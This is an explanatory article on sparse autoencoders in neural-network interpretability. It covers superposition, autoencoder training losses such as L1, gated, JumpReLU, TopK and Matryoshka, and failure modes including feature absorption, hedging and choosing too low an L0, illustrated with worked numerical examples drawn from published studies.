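# Sparse autoencoders and the comparison of learned features with known ones

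## What a sparse autoencoder does and what counts as a known feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list that it learns during training. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, hope that each direction represents one thing the larger network tracks, such as text in Arabic script or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody has the true list for a language model, so researchers compare the learned directions with features they know from some other source. How useful the comparison is depends a good deal on what "know" means in each case.

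### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. This list, treated as a vector, is the layer's activation. A language model produces one activation per layer for every token, the word or piece of a word that it reads as a unit. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with three neurons. If its activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) over many inputs about cats, the arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate for the "cat direction". Real layers are much wider, with 512 numbers in even a very small language model, but a direction is defined in the same way.

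A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. This definition is loose and hard to tighten. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, then a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model found before any chemist did would not be a feature. They tentatively settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a whole neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

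The simplest place to look for a feature is a single neuron, which is one number in the list and one axis of the space. This sometimes works in vision networks, which contain neurons that fire on curves and little else. It works much less often in language models, though researchers disagree about how hard the typical neuron is to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic.

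### Superposition and the linear assumption

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions evenly spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference causes little error when features are rare, because neighbours are seldom active together and the network can clip small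 false signals to zero.

Wide layers have far more room than the pentagon suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) ranks the quantities by order of magnitude, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

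If features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to mixtures of features. Mixtures can also arise when there are enough neurons, because the architecture fixes the neuron axes while training determines the feature directions, and the two need not line up, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in the same way for two of the features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training will favour it.

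Describing features as directions assumes that an activation is the sum, over the features present, of each feature's strength times its direction. A feature may be a complicated function of the text, as only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. The main reason to believe this assumption is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, which can pick out a direction in one step.

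The assumption that features are directions has survived at least one apparent counterexample, which Li and colleagues found. Nanda and colleagues then found another way to describe the features under which they were directions, as Bricken and colleagues recount. This result supports the assumption but also weakens it, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

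### One pass through the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the reconstruction. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

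Each unit $i$ in the middle is a latent, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly it is active. Its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a vector of length 1, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. $W_e$ holds the encoder's weights. The decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ is the same starting point for every reconstruction. The encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ sets how strong a signal must be before a latent becomes active, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents.

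Two dimensions and three latents are enough to see it run. Let the decoder bias be (0.5, 0.5), let every encoder bias be −0.1, and let each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction. The activation is (−0.7, 2.1). Subtracting the decoder bias leaves (−1.2, 1.6), and the encoder compares this with each direction in turn:

| Latent | Decoder direction | Dot product | After encoder bias | After ReLU |
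|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1.2 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.56 | −0.66 | 0 |

Only latent 2 is active. The decoder computes (0.5, 0.5) + 1.9 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.64, 2.02), which is 0.1 away from the activation.

Now suppose the features behind latents 1 and 2 occur together, each at strength 1. The activation is (0.9, 1.3), or (0.4, 0.8) after subtraction. The two directions partly cancel, so latents 1 and 2 each come out at only 0.3, and the reconstruction of (0.62, 0.74) is poor. The activation is also ambiguous. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 add up to (0.4, 0.8), but so do strengths of 2.2, 2 and 1, and infinitely many other combinations. With more directions than dimensions, the activation alone is not enough to determine which features were present. A preference for sparse combinations resolves the ambiguity, and training enforces it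 by rewarding a close reconstruction and discouraging activity spread over many latents.

Mathematicians have stronger methods for finding sparse sums than this one-step encoder. Bricken and colleagues tried several but chose the encoder because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the network itself, built from equally simple layers, cannot access.

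Many researchers, including Bricken and colleagues, call the latents "features", which seems to assume that they match the network's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used $\mathbf{g}_j$ for the network's own unknown features and $\mathbf{f}_k$ for the learned directions. Their stated aim is for every $\mathbf{g}_j$ to have some $\mathbf{f}_k$ close to it, but the training objective does not include $\mathbf{g}_j$.

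### From image patches to GPT-4

Sparse coding is older than language models. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), rewrote patches of natural scenes as sparse sums of learned patterns, and the patterns resembled the receptive fields of cells in visual cortex. In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture applied sparse coding to the superposition problem. Its interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, described a simple autoencoder that found the directions used to build artificial activations. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to two small public language models, and Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied it to a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The method reached commercial systems in 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling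 Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Confidence in the method then fell. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams' maps of the same model did not match, and features that had looked clearly defined turned out to fire on all sorts of loosely related text.

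### Four sources of known features

A reference feature is the known feature with which a researcher compares a latent. Researchers know the most about features they have planted in artificial data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at random strengths. They therefore know every feature's direction, how often it occurs and how strong it is in each sample. No one knows the features of a real network this completely. But this method assumes superposition and linearity, so the test can only show whether an autoencoder works when those assumptions hold.

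Human labels let researchers make the comparison on real models. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no tasks on text, covering properties such as sentiment and language, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. In these tasks, the researcher knows a fact about the input but is guessing that the network represents it, and does so as one direction. Gao and colleagues concede that their measure "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural".

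Board games make it safer to guess which features a model has learned. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses models that learned Othello and chess from transcripts of moves. The moves determine the position on the board, so labelling it requires no judgement. Researchers had already shown that a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can recover the position from these models. The models therefore contain this information, though they do not necessarily store it square by square, as a person would list it.

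A third source of known features is another autoencoder, whose latents are known only in the sense that their directions are on record. Agreement between two autoencoders is still some evidence that a latent is not an accident of training. Runs that start from different random weights have no obvious reason to produce the same accident, although shared data and a shared objective could lead both to the same mistake. Disagreement is common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the latents were shared. They advise treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of what the model "truly" uses. The latents that do recur may deserve more trust, because Gerasimov, Rusalev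 and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that they carry most of the signal that matters for prediction.

Biology provides references that do not depend on artificial networks. Physiologists measured the receptive fields of cells in visual cortex decades before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. Those measurements are solid evidence about cells, but not about what an artificial network ought to contain, and a learned feature can be said to "resemble" a receptive field even when the two differ considerably. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* reports that Ringach compared macaque cells with the output of independent component analysis, a close relative of sparse coding, and found important differences in structure. Other biological comparisons use brain scans, or protein databases in which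 the reference is again a label that people assigned.

### Recovered, nameable, used

One latent in Bricken and colleagues' model is active on Arabic script. It helps to separate three claims that people tend to conflate when they discuss matching.

The first claim, that the autoencoder recovered a direction, means that some latent matches a reference feature above a stated threshold. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their language model from a different random start and fitted an autoencoder to it. They then looked for the latent whose activity best tracked that of the original latent over about 41 million tokens, and found one with a correlation of 0.91. With the second latent as the reference, that correlation meets most standards for recovery.

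A person can also name the latent, in this case after Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The match is weaker in the other direction, because the latent is inactive on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent is active.

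An experiment is needed to show whether the network uses the direction. Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero and ran the rest of the model, which then predicted Arabic tokens less accurately. The test matters because an autoencoder is trained only on activations, so it could in theory pick up a pattern in the text that passes through the layer without affecting anything the model does. Such a latent might still recur from run to run and have a clear name.

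An autoencoder can also recover a planted feature exactly even though the feature means nothing and there is no network to use it. This is the case when it finds one of Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 random directions.

A readable description of a feature is weak evidence that the autoencoder learned the direction it describes, and no evidence that later layers use that direction. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) calls a feature interpretable when its values follow the presence or absence of a single concept, and a feature can have a description in words and fall well short of that standard. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe latents, then scored each description by how well a model could use it to predict the latent's activity. The description "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A description can also score well when it is too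 broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" did well. When Korznikov and colleagues held parts of their autoencoders at or near random values throughout training, automated interpretability scores reached 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal training.

A model can use a feature whether or not anyone has named it. Cunningham and colleagues ranked latents by their effect on how a model completes sentences like "Alice gave a snack to", without using descriptions of the latents. A model can also use features that an autoencoder has not recovered. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. Some of that loss may come from latents with the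 right direction but the wrong strength. The rest presumably comes from features that GPT-4 uses but nobody has yet recovered or named.

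## Choosing a training objective and a sparsity level

Nobody knows a network's own features, so researchers train sparse autoencoders on two measurable goals, reconstructing the activation closely and using few latents. On artificial data, this sometimes recovers every planted feature exactly. But it is easy to construct cases in which a wrong dictionary scores better than the right one, and there is fairly good evidence that something similar happens in language models.

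### The basic loss

For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, Bricken and colleagues minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term of the training loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' activity multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. A larger $\lambda$ makes the latents sparser and the reconstruction less accurate.

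Training makes small changes to the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. A small change almost never alters how many latents are active, so a penalty on that count, L0, provides no gradient for training to follow. The sum of the latents' strengths does respond to small changes, so the loss penalises the sum instead. But the sum is only a proxy for the count, because one latent at strength 2 adds the same penalty as two latents at strength 1.

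The L1 penalty can also be lowered without reducing the number of active latents. If a latent's activity halves while its decoder direction doubles in length, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty on that latent halves. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) follows Bricken and colleagues in preventing this by holding every decoder direction to length 1. Another solution is to multiply each latent's activity in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so that the halving and doubling cancel.

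### Shrinkage

Even with the loophole closed, the L1 penalty distorts the result. Take a single latent whose direction matches a feature exactly, and suppose the feature is present at strength $x = 1$. Let $z$ be the latent's activity and let $\lambda = 0.2$. The loss is

$$(1-z)^2 + 0.2z$$

At $z = 1$ the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.2. At $z = 0.9$ the loss falls to 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. This is the minimum, because the derivative, $-2(1-z) + 0.2$, is zero there. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the feature even though a perfect reconstruction is possible. With $\lambda = 1$, the value that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use to illustrate this effect, the activity is 0.5.

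In general the minimum lies at $x - \lambda/2$, so each feature loses the same amount regardless of its strength, and weak features lose a larger share. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 0.3 comes out a third too low, and a feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. Rajamanoharan and colleagues present evidence that the penalty also leaves the autoencoder with worse directions, which scaling the activities back up after training cannot repair.

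### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

The encoder's output determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. Only the first of these needs a sparsity penalty. The gated autoencoder separates them by computing two signals for each latent:

$$\tilde f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}\big[\pi^{\text{gate}}_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0\big]\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pi^{\text{mag}}_i(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

The gate signal $\pi^{\text{gate}}_i$ switches the latent on or off, and the magnitude signal $\pi^{\text{mag}}_i$ sets its strength. The switch returns only 0 or 1, so, like a count, it gives no slope to train on. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this with a loss of three terms. The first is the usual squared error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the gate signal before it becomes 0 or 1, with negative values set to zero. With only these two terms, nothing would prevent the penalty from closing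 every gate. The third term is the squared error of a second reconstruction, built from the gate signals alone, which keeps the gates open for latents that help. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it cannot distort the real one.

The additional term increases the compute needed for each training step by about 50%. To keep the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents. On a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the gated version needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. In a small double-blind study, expert raters found the gated version's latents about as interpretable as the ordinary ones, though the results did not establish which were better.

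In practice the two signals share the same encoder direction and differ only in scale and bias, which makes the gate equivalent to a threshold. The JumpReLU autoencoder applies that threshold directly:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The pentagon of five features shows the advantage of a JumpReLU over an ordinary ReLU. Each feature at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on its neighbours. An ordinary ReLU can remove this false signal only if the encoder bias subtracts 0.31 from everything, which reduces the true signal to 0.69. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 removes the false signal and leaves the true one at 1.

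Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train these autoencoders with a penalty on L0 itself, $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. Since strength plays no part in this penalty, it does not cause shrinkage. The difficulty is how to train the threshold. Raising it by a tiny amount changes nothing on almost any single input. Over many inputs, however, a few always lie close to the threshold, and a small rise switches those off. The average loss therefore does have a slope:

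$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\;\big|\;\pi_i(\mathbf{x})=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $\pi_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's signal before the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of inputs at the threshold. The expectation is the average reduction in reconstruction error from activating the latent on these borderline inputs, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for activating it. Training raises the threshold when the reduction is smaller than the penalty and lowers it when the reduction is larger. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from inputs in a narrow window around the threshold. After they scaled the activations to a standard size, a window of 0.001 worked well across models and layers.

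In tests on Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU reconstructions were consistently more accurate than gated ones at equal L0. But JumpReLU dictionaries had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents.

Anthropic later published a different recipe for JumpReLU autoencoders, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use in *Sparse but Wrong*. When decoder directions have length 1, it replaces the count with $\tanh(4 f_i)$ for each latent. An activity of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the penalty, an activity of 1 adds 0.999, and an activity of 2 adds almost the same amount as an activity of 1. This is close to a count, but it has a slope for weak activations, where a slope is most useful for training.

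### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder computes every latent's signal, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it, and the loss no longer pushes activities towards zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as accurate as TopK on Gemma 2 9B, and often slightly better. JumpReLU also takes less computation to run, because it does not need to sort the signals.

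TopK allows the same number of latents on every input, which is hard to justify if some inputs contain more features than others. BatchTopK instead keeps the $b \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $b$ inputs. If $k$ is 2 and the batch holds two inputs, a simple input might get one latent and a complicated one three. After training, researchers convert the model into a JumpReLU autoencoder with a single threshold for all latents, so the latents active on an input no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

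All of these designs can leave dead latents, which never activate. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error gives it no gradient that could revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically gave dead latents new starting weights. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders usually have an auxiliary loss instead. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, the dead latents with the strongest signals produce their own reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of that part, and training minimises $\lVert\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\rVert_2^2$. A latent that learns to reconstruct this missing part well will eventually have a strong enough signal to activate normally. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 512 dead latents at a time. Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe is simpler and adds a small penalty for the distance between a dead latent's signal and its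 threshold, which gradually pulls the signal up.

### Absorption

These variants remove shrinkage, but they all still reward sparsity, which can itself favour a wrong dictionary. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two orthogonal directions of length 1. Ignoring other features, an input about a cat activates only the animal direction, and an input about a dog activates both.

A researcher would want one latent for each direction. Both are then active at strength 1 on a dog input, so L0 and L1 are both 2. If the dog latent is replaced with one that points along the sum of the two directions, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, the new latent can reproduce the whole dog input by itself at strength 1.41. L0 falls to 1, L1 falls to 1.41, and the reconstruction is equally good, but the new latent's cosine with the dog direction is only 0.71.

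An ordinary encoder can implement this solution, as the following weights show:

| Latent | Decoder direction | Encoder weights | Activity on a cat | Activity on a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal | animal − dog | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (animal + dog) / √2 | √2 × dog | 0 | 1.41 |

Latent 1 has exactly the right decoder direction, and anyone looking at its strongest examples would probably label it "animal", yet it is inactive on every dog. Latent 2 is active only on dogs, but half of what it adds to the reconstruction is "animal". This dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one at any positive $\lambda$. An L0 penalty has the same effect, and in a TopK autoencoder the absorbed solution frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

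Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a general feature fails to activate on specific cases that have their own latents. It requires a hierarchy in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to track cities in the United States but stays inactive on New York and Detroit, which each have a separate latent. Such gaps are easy to miss because the latent's strongest examples all look right.

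Chanin and another group of co-authors had looked for absorption in language models in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, and studied the first letter of a word, a property that anyone can check. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders, which fits the arithmetic above. A wide dictionary has room for a separate latent for each special case, and strong pressure towards sparsity favours learning those latents.

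### Splitting

Wide dictionaries also cause feature splitting, in which a feature that has one latent in a small dictionary has two or more in a larger one, each covering part of the original. *A is for Absorption* detects this with a classifier limited to $k$ latents. If one latent covers all words beginning with a given letter, allowing a second should hardly help. The paper measures this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Adding a second latent barely changed the score for the letter N but raised it sharply for L, which means that the L words were divided between latents. Splitting was more frequent at higher sparsity.

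It is less clear that splitting is an error. If a network represents dog breeds separately, a dictionary with a latent for each breed is more accurate than one with a single dog latent. But optimizing for sparsity also favors latents for combinations that the network does not represent as units. Suppose the network represents "red" and "triangle" separately, as orthogonal directions of length 1. A latent for "red triangle" then replaces two active latents with one and cuts L1 from 2 to 1.41, as in the dog example. Till described this problem in 2024. The main drawback of such a latent is that it takes up a place in the dictionary, which matters less as the dictionary grows. A larger dictionary may therefore hold more of the network's features but also more combinations that are not features.

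### Matryoshka autoencoders

The Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to prevent absorption by making general latents useful on their own. It orders the latents and computes a reconstruction from the first $m_1$, another from the first $m_2$, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

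Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, which is zero in the TopK versions. The last term is the loss for dead latents.

In the dog example, suppose the innermost level contains only the animal latent. If this latent is active on a dog input, it accounts for the animal direction and leaves a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption therefore increases the inner level's error by 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.2 at that level and 0.12 at the outer one, so the animal latent stays active on dogs.

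*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that Matryoshka autoencoders tend to reconstruct activations less accurately than other designs, but that their latents were the closest to the planted features. One weakness of the design is that each inner level is in effect a very small dictionary, and small dictionaries fail in a different way.

### Hedging when the dictionary is too small

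If a dictionary has fewer latents than the network has features, one might hope that it would represent some features correctly and ignore the rest. Chanin and colleagues show that it generally does not. They created data from two planted features, orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions, and trained an autoencoder with a single latent. The first feature was present in a quarter of the samples. They then varied how often the second feature accompanied it:

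| Relation between the features | Second feature's frequency when the first is present | Second feature's frequency when the first is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature alone |
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second, if the L1 penalty was weak |
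| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

They call this mixing feature hedging, and the reconstruction error causes it. Suppose the general feature in a hierarchy occurs alone in 30% of samples and together with the specific one in 10%. A latent that points exactly along the general feature makes no error on the 30% and a squared error of 1 on the 10%, for an average of 0.1. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards the specific feature, the error on the 30% rises to 0.08, but the error on the 10% falls to 0.45. This gives the lowest possible average, 0.07. Because the loss squares the errors, a small error on many inputs adds less to it than a large one on a few. If the features instead occur together in 30% of samples and the general one occurs alone in 10%, the best direction is about 40 degrees away from the general feature, nearly halfway to the specific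 one.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not stop a latent from mixing features that form a hierarchy. The specific feature is present only when the latent is already active, so mixing it in does not make the latent active more often. For the same reason, a stronger penalty does not help with negative correlations, where mixing makes the latent active less often if anything. It did help with positive correlations, where the latent mixed features at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder two latents, it separated the correlated features correctly. In the hierarchical case, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

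Absorption and hedging can both produce a direction that mixes two features, but they affect the encoder and decoder differently. Hedging mixes the specific feature into the latent's encoder and decoder to about the same degree. In absorption, as with latent 1 in the dog example, the general latent's decoder is correct, but its encoder contains the specific feature with a minus sign.

Chanin and colleagues use this difference to measure hedging in language models. They train an autoencoder, add 64 latents, and continue training. As a control, they train the original autoencoder for the same additional time without adding latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder should change along the new latent's direction. The hedging degree is the average size of this change minus the change along 64 random directions. Absorption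 cannot explain a change in the decoder, since it alters only the general latent's encoder.

Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma-2-2b, a model with two billion parameters, the hedging degree never reached zero and was much higher at 4,096 latents and below. BatchTopK autoencoders showed more hedging than those with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages positive mixtures. A change in an old latent shows only that the dictionary reorganised. Concluding that the earlier direction was wrong also requires assuming that the new latent is a real feature.

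One example makes that assumption more plausible. Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192 and found that it was active on web-page code that loads a CSS stylesheet. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction was active on "rel", the HTML attribute that specifies how a linked file relates to the page. Stylesheets are one kind of file that "rel" introduces, so this is the hierarchy one would expect to produce hedging, though it is a single case.

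### Balancing absorption against hedging

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so there may be no size at which both disappear. Matryoshka autoencoders face both problems at once, but absorption subtracts specific features from the general latent's encoder while hedging adds them, so in principle the two can cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave each level of the Matryoshka loss its own weight $\beta_m$ to control the balance between them.

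The first test of this approach used a general feature with three specific ones beneath it. The dictionary showed absorption when the inner level had no weight, and hedging when the inner level alone shaped the general latent. With an inner-level weight of 0.25, it was nearly perfect.

For Gemma-2-2b they used five levels, from 128 latents to 32,768, and gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost level had a weight of about 0.32. This autoencoder did better than both an ordinary one and a standard Matryoshka one on several measures, including one for splitting, and still did well on absorption. Two of the measures should capture the same thing, yet one of them kept improving at higher weights, and Chanin and colleagues say they do not fully understand why. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every pair of features, since the right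 value differs from pair to pair, so the cancellation seems useful but incomplete.

### Mixing when L0 is too low

A dictionary with enough latents can still learn the wrong features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 40% of samples, so the true L0, the average number of features present, was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each came to include some of the first feature, or a negative amount of it when the correlations were negative. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance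 to the planted features.

They calculate the incentive for a case with two orthogonal features, $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$, each of strength 1. In 40% of samples only $\mathbf{f}_1$ is present, in another 40% both are, and in the rest neither is. The dictionary has one latent for each feature, but only one latent may be active at a time. With the correct directions, the error is 0 when $\mathbf{f}_1$ is alone and 1 when both are present, because the autoencoder can represent only one of them. The average error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points towards $0.6\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.4\,\mathbf{f}_2$, the error is 0.308 when $\mathbf{f}_1$ is alone and 0.077 when both are present, and the average falls to 0.154.

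The same two latents could reconstruct every sample perfectly, with only one active per sample, if one pointed along $\mathbf{f}_1$ and the other along the sum of both features. This is the absorbed solution from the dog example. An L0 that is too low can therefore lead to hedging or absorption, depending on how the features occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for TopK autoencoders without bias terms. If some inputs contain more features than the autoencoder may use, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it. The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, whether or not they are correlated. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not mix at all at an L0 of 1.8, probably because the trained autoencoders have a decoder bias, which can account for a feature's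 average contribution. In the one-latent experiments on hedging, the decoder bias learned the independent second feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency. Few features in language are likely to be completely uncorrelated, so this exception is of limited help in practice.

A larger experiment used 50 randomly correlated features with a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder with the right L0 recovered all of them. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. Starting with too low an L0 was also hard to correct later. An autoencoder whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

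These results cast doubt on a standard way of comparing autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder from the 50 planted directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder at the same L0, so choosing by reconstruction error would discard the correct dictionary. The evidence for gated and JumpReLU autoencoders comes largely from such comparisons. It shows that they represent activations more efficiently, which is useful in itself, but at low L0 some of that efficiency may come from mixing features.

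### Setting the dictionary size and L0 in practice

For a language model, nobody can look up the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for its effects in the decoder. If many latents have each picked up a little of the same feature, their directions will be more alike. Two latents that each contain a shared feature with a cosine of 0.3, for example, gain 0.09 in cosine with each other. Their measure, $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions:

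$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\big|$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. With the 50 planted features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was also roughly lowest there when the features had to share 40 dimensions and so could not all be orthogonal.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many values of L0. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. As an independent check, they trained small classifiers on a few latents at a time for more than 100 labelled tasks, and the classifiers also did best at an L0 of around 200. They estimated that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b was 200 to 250. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

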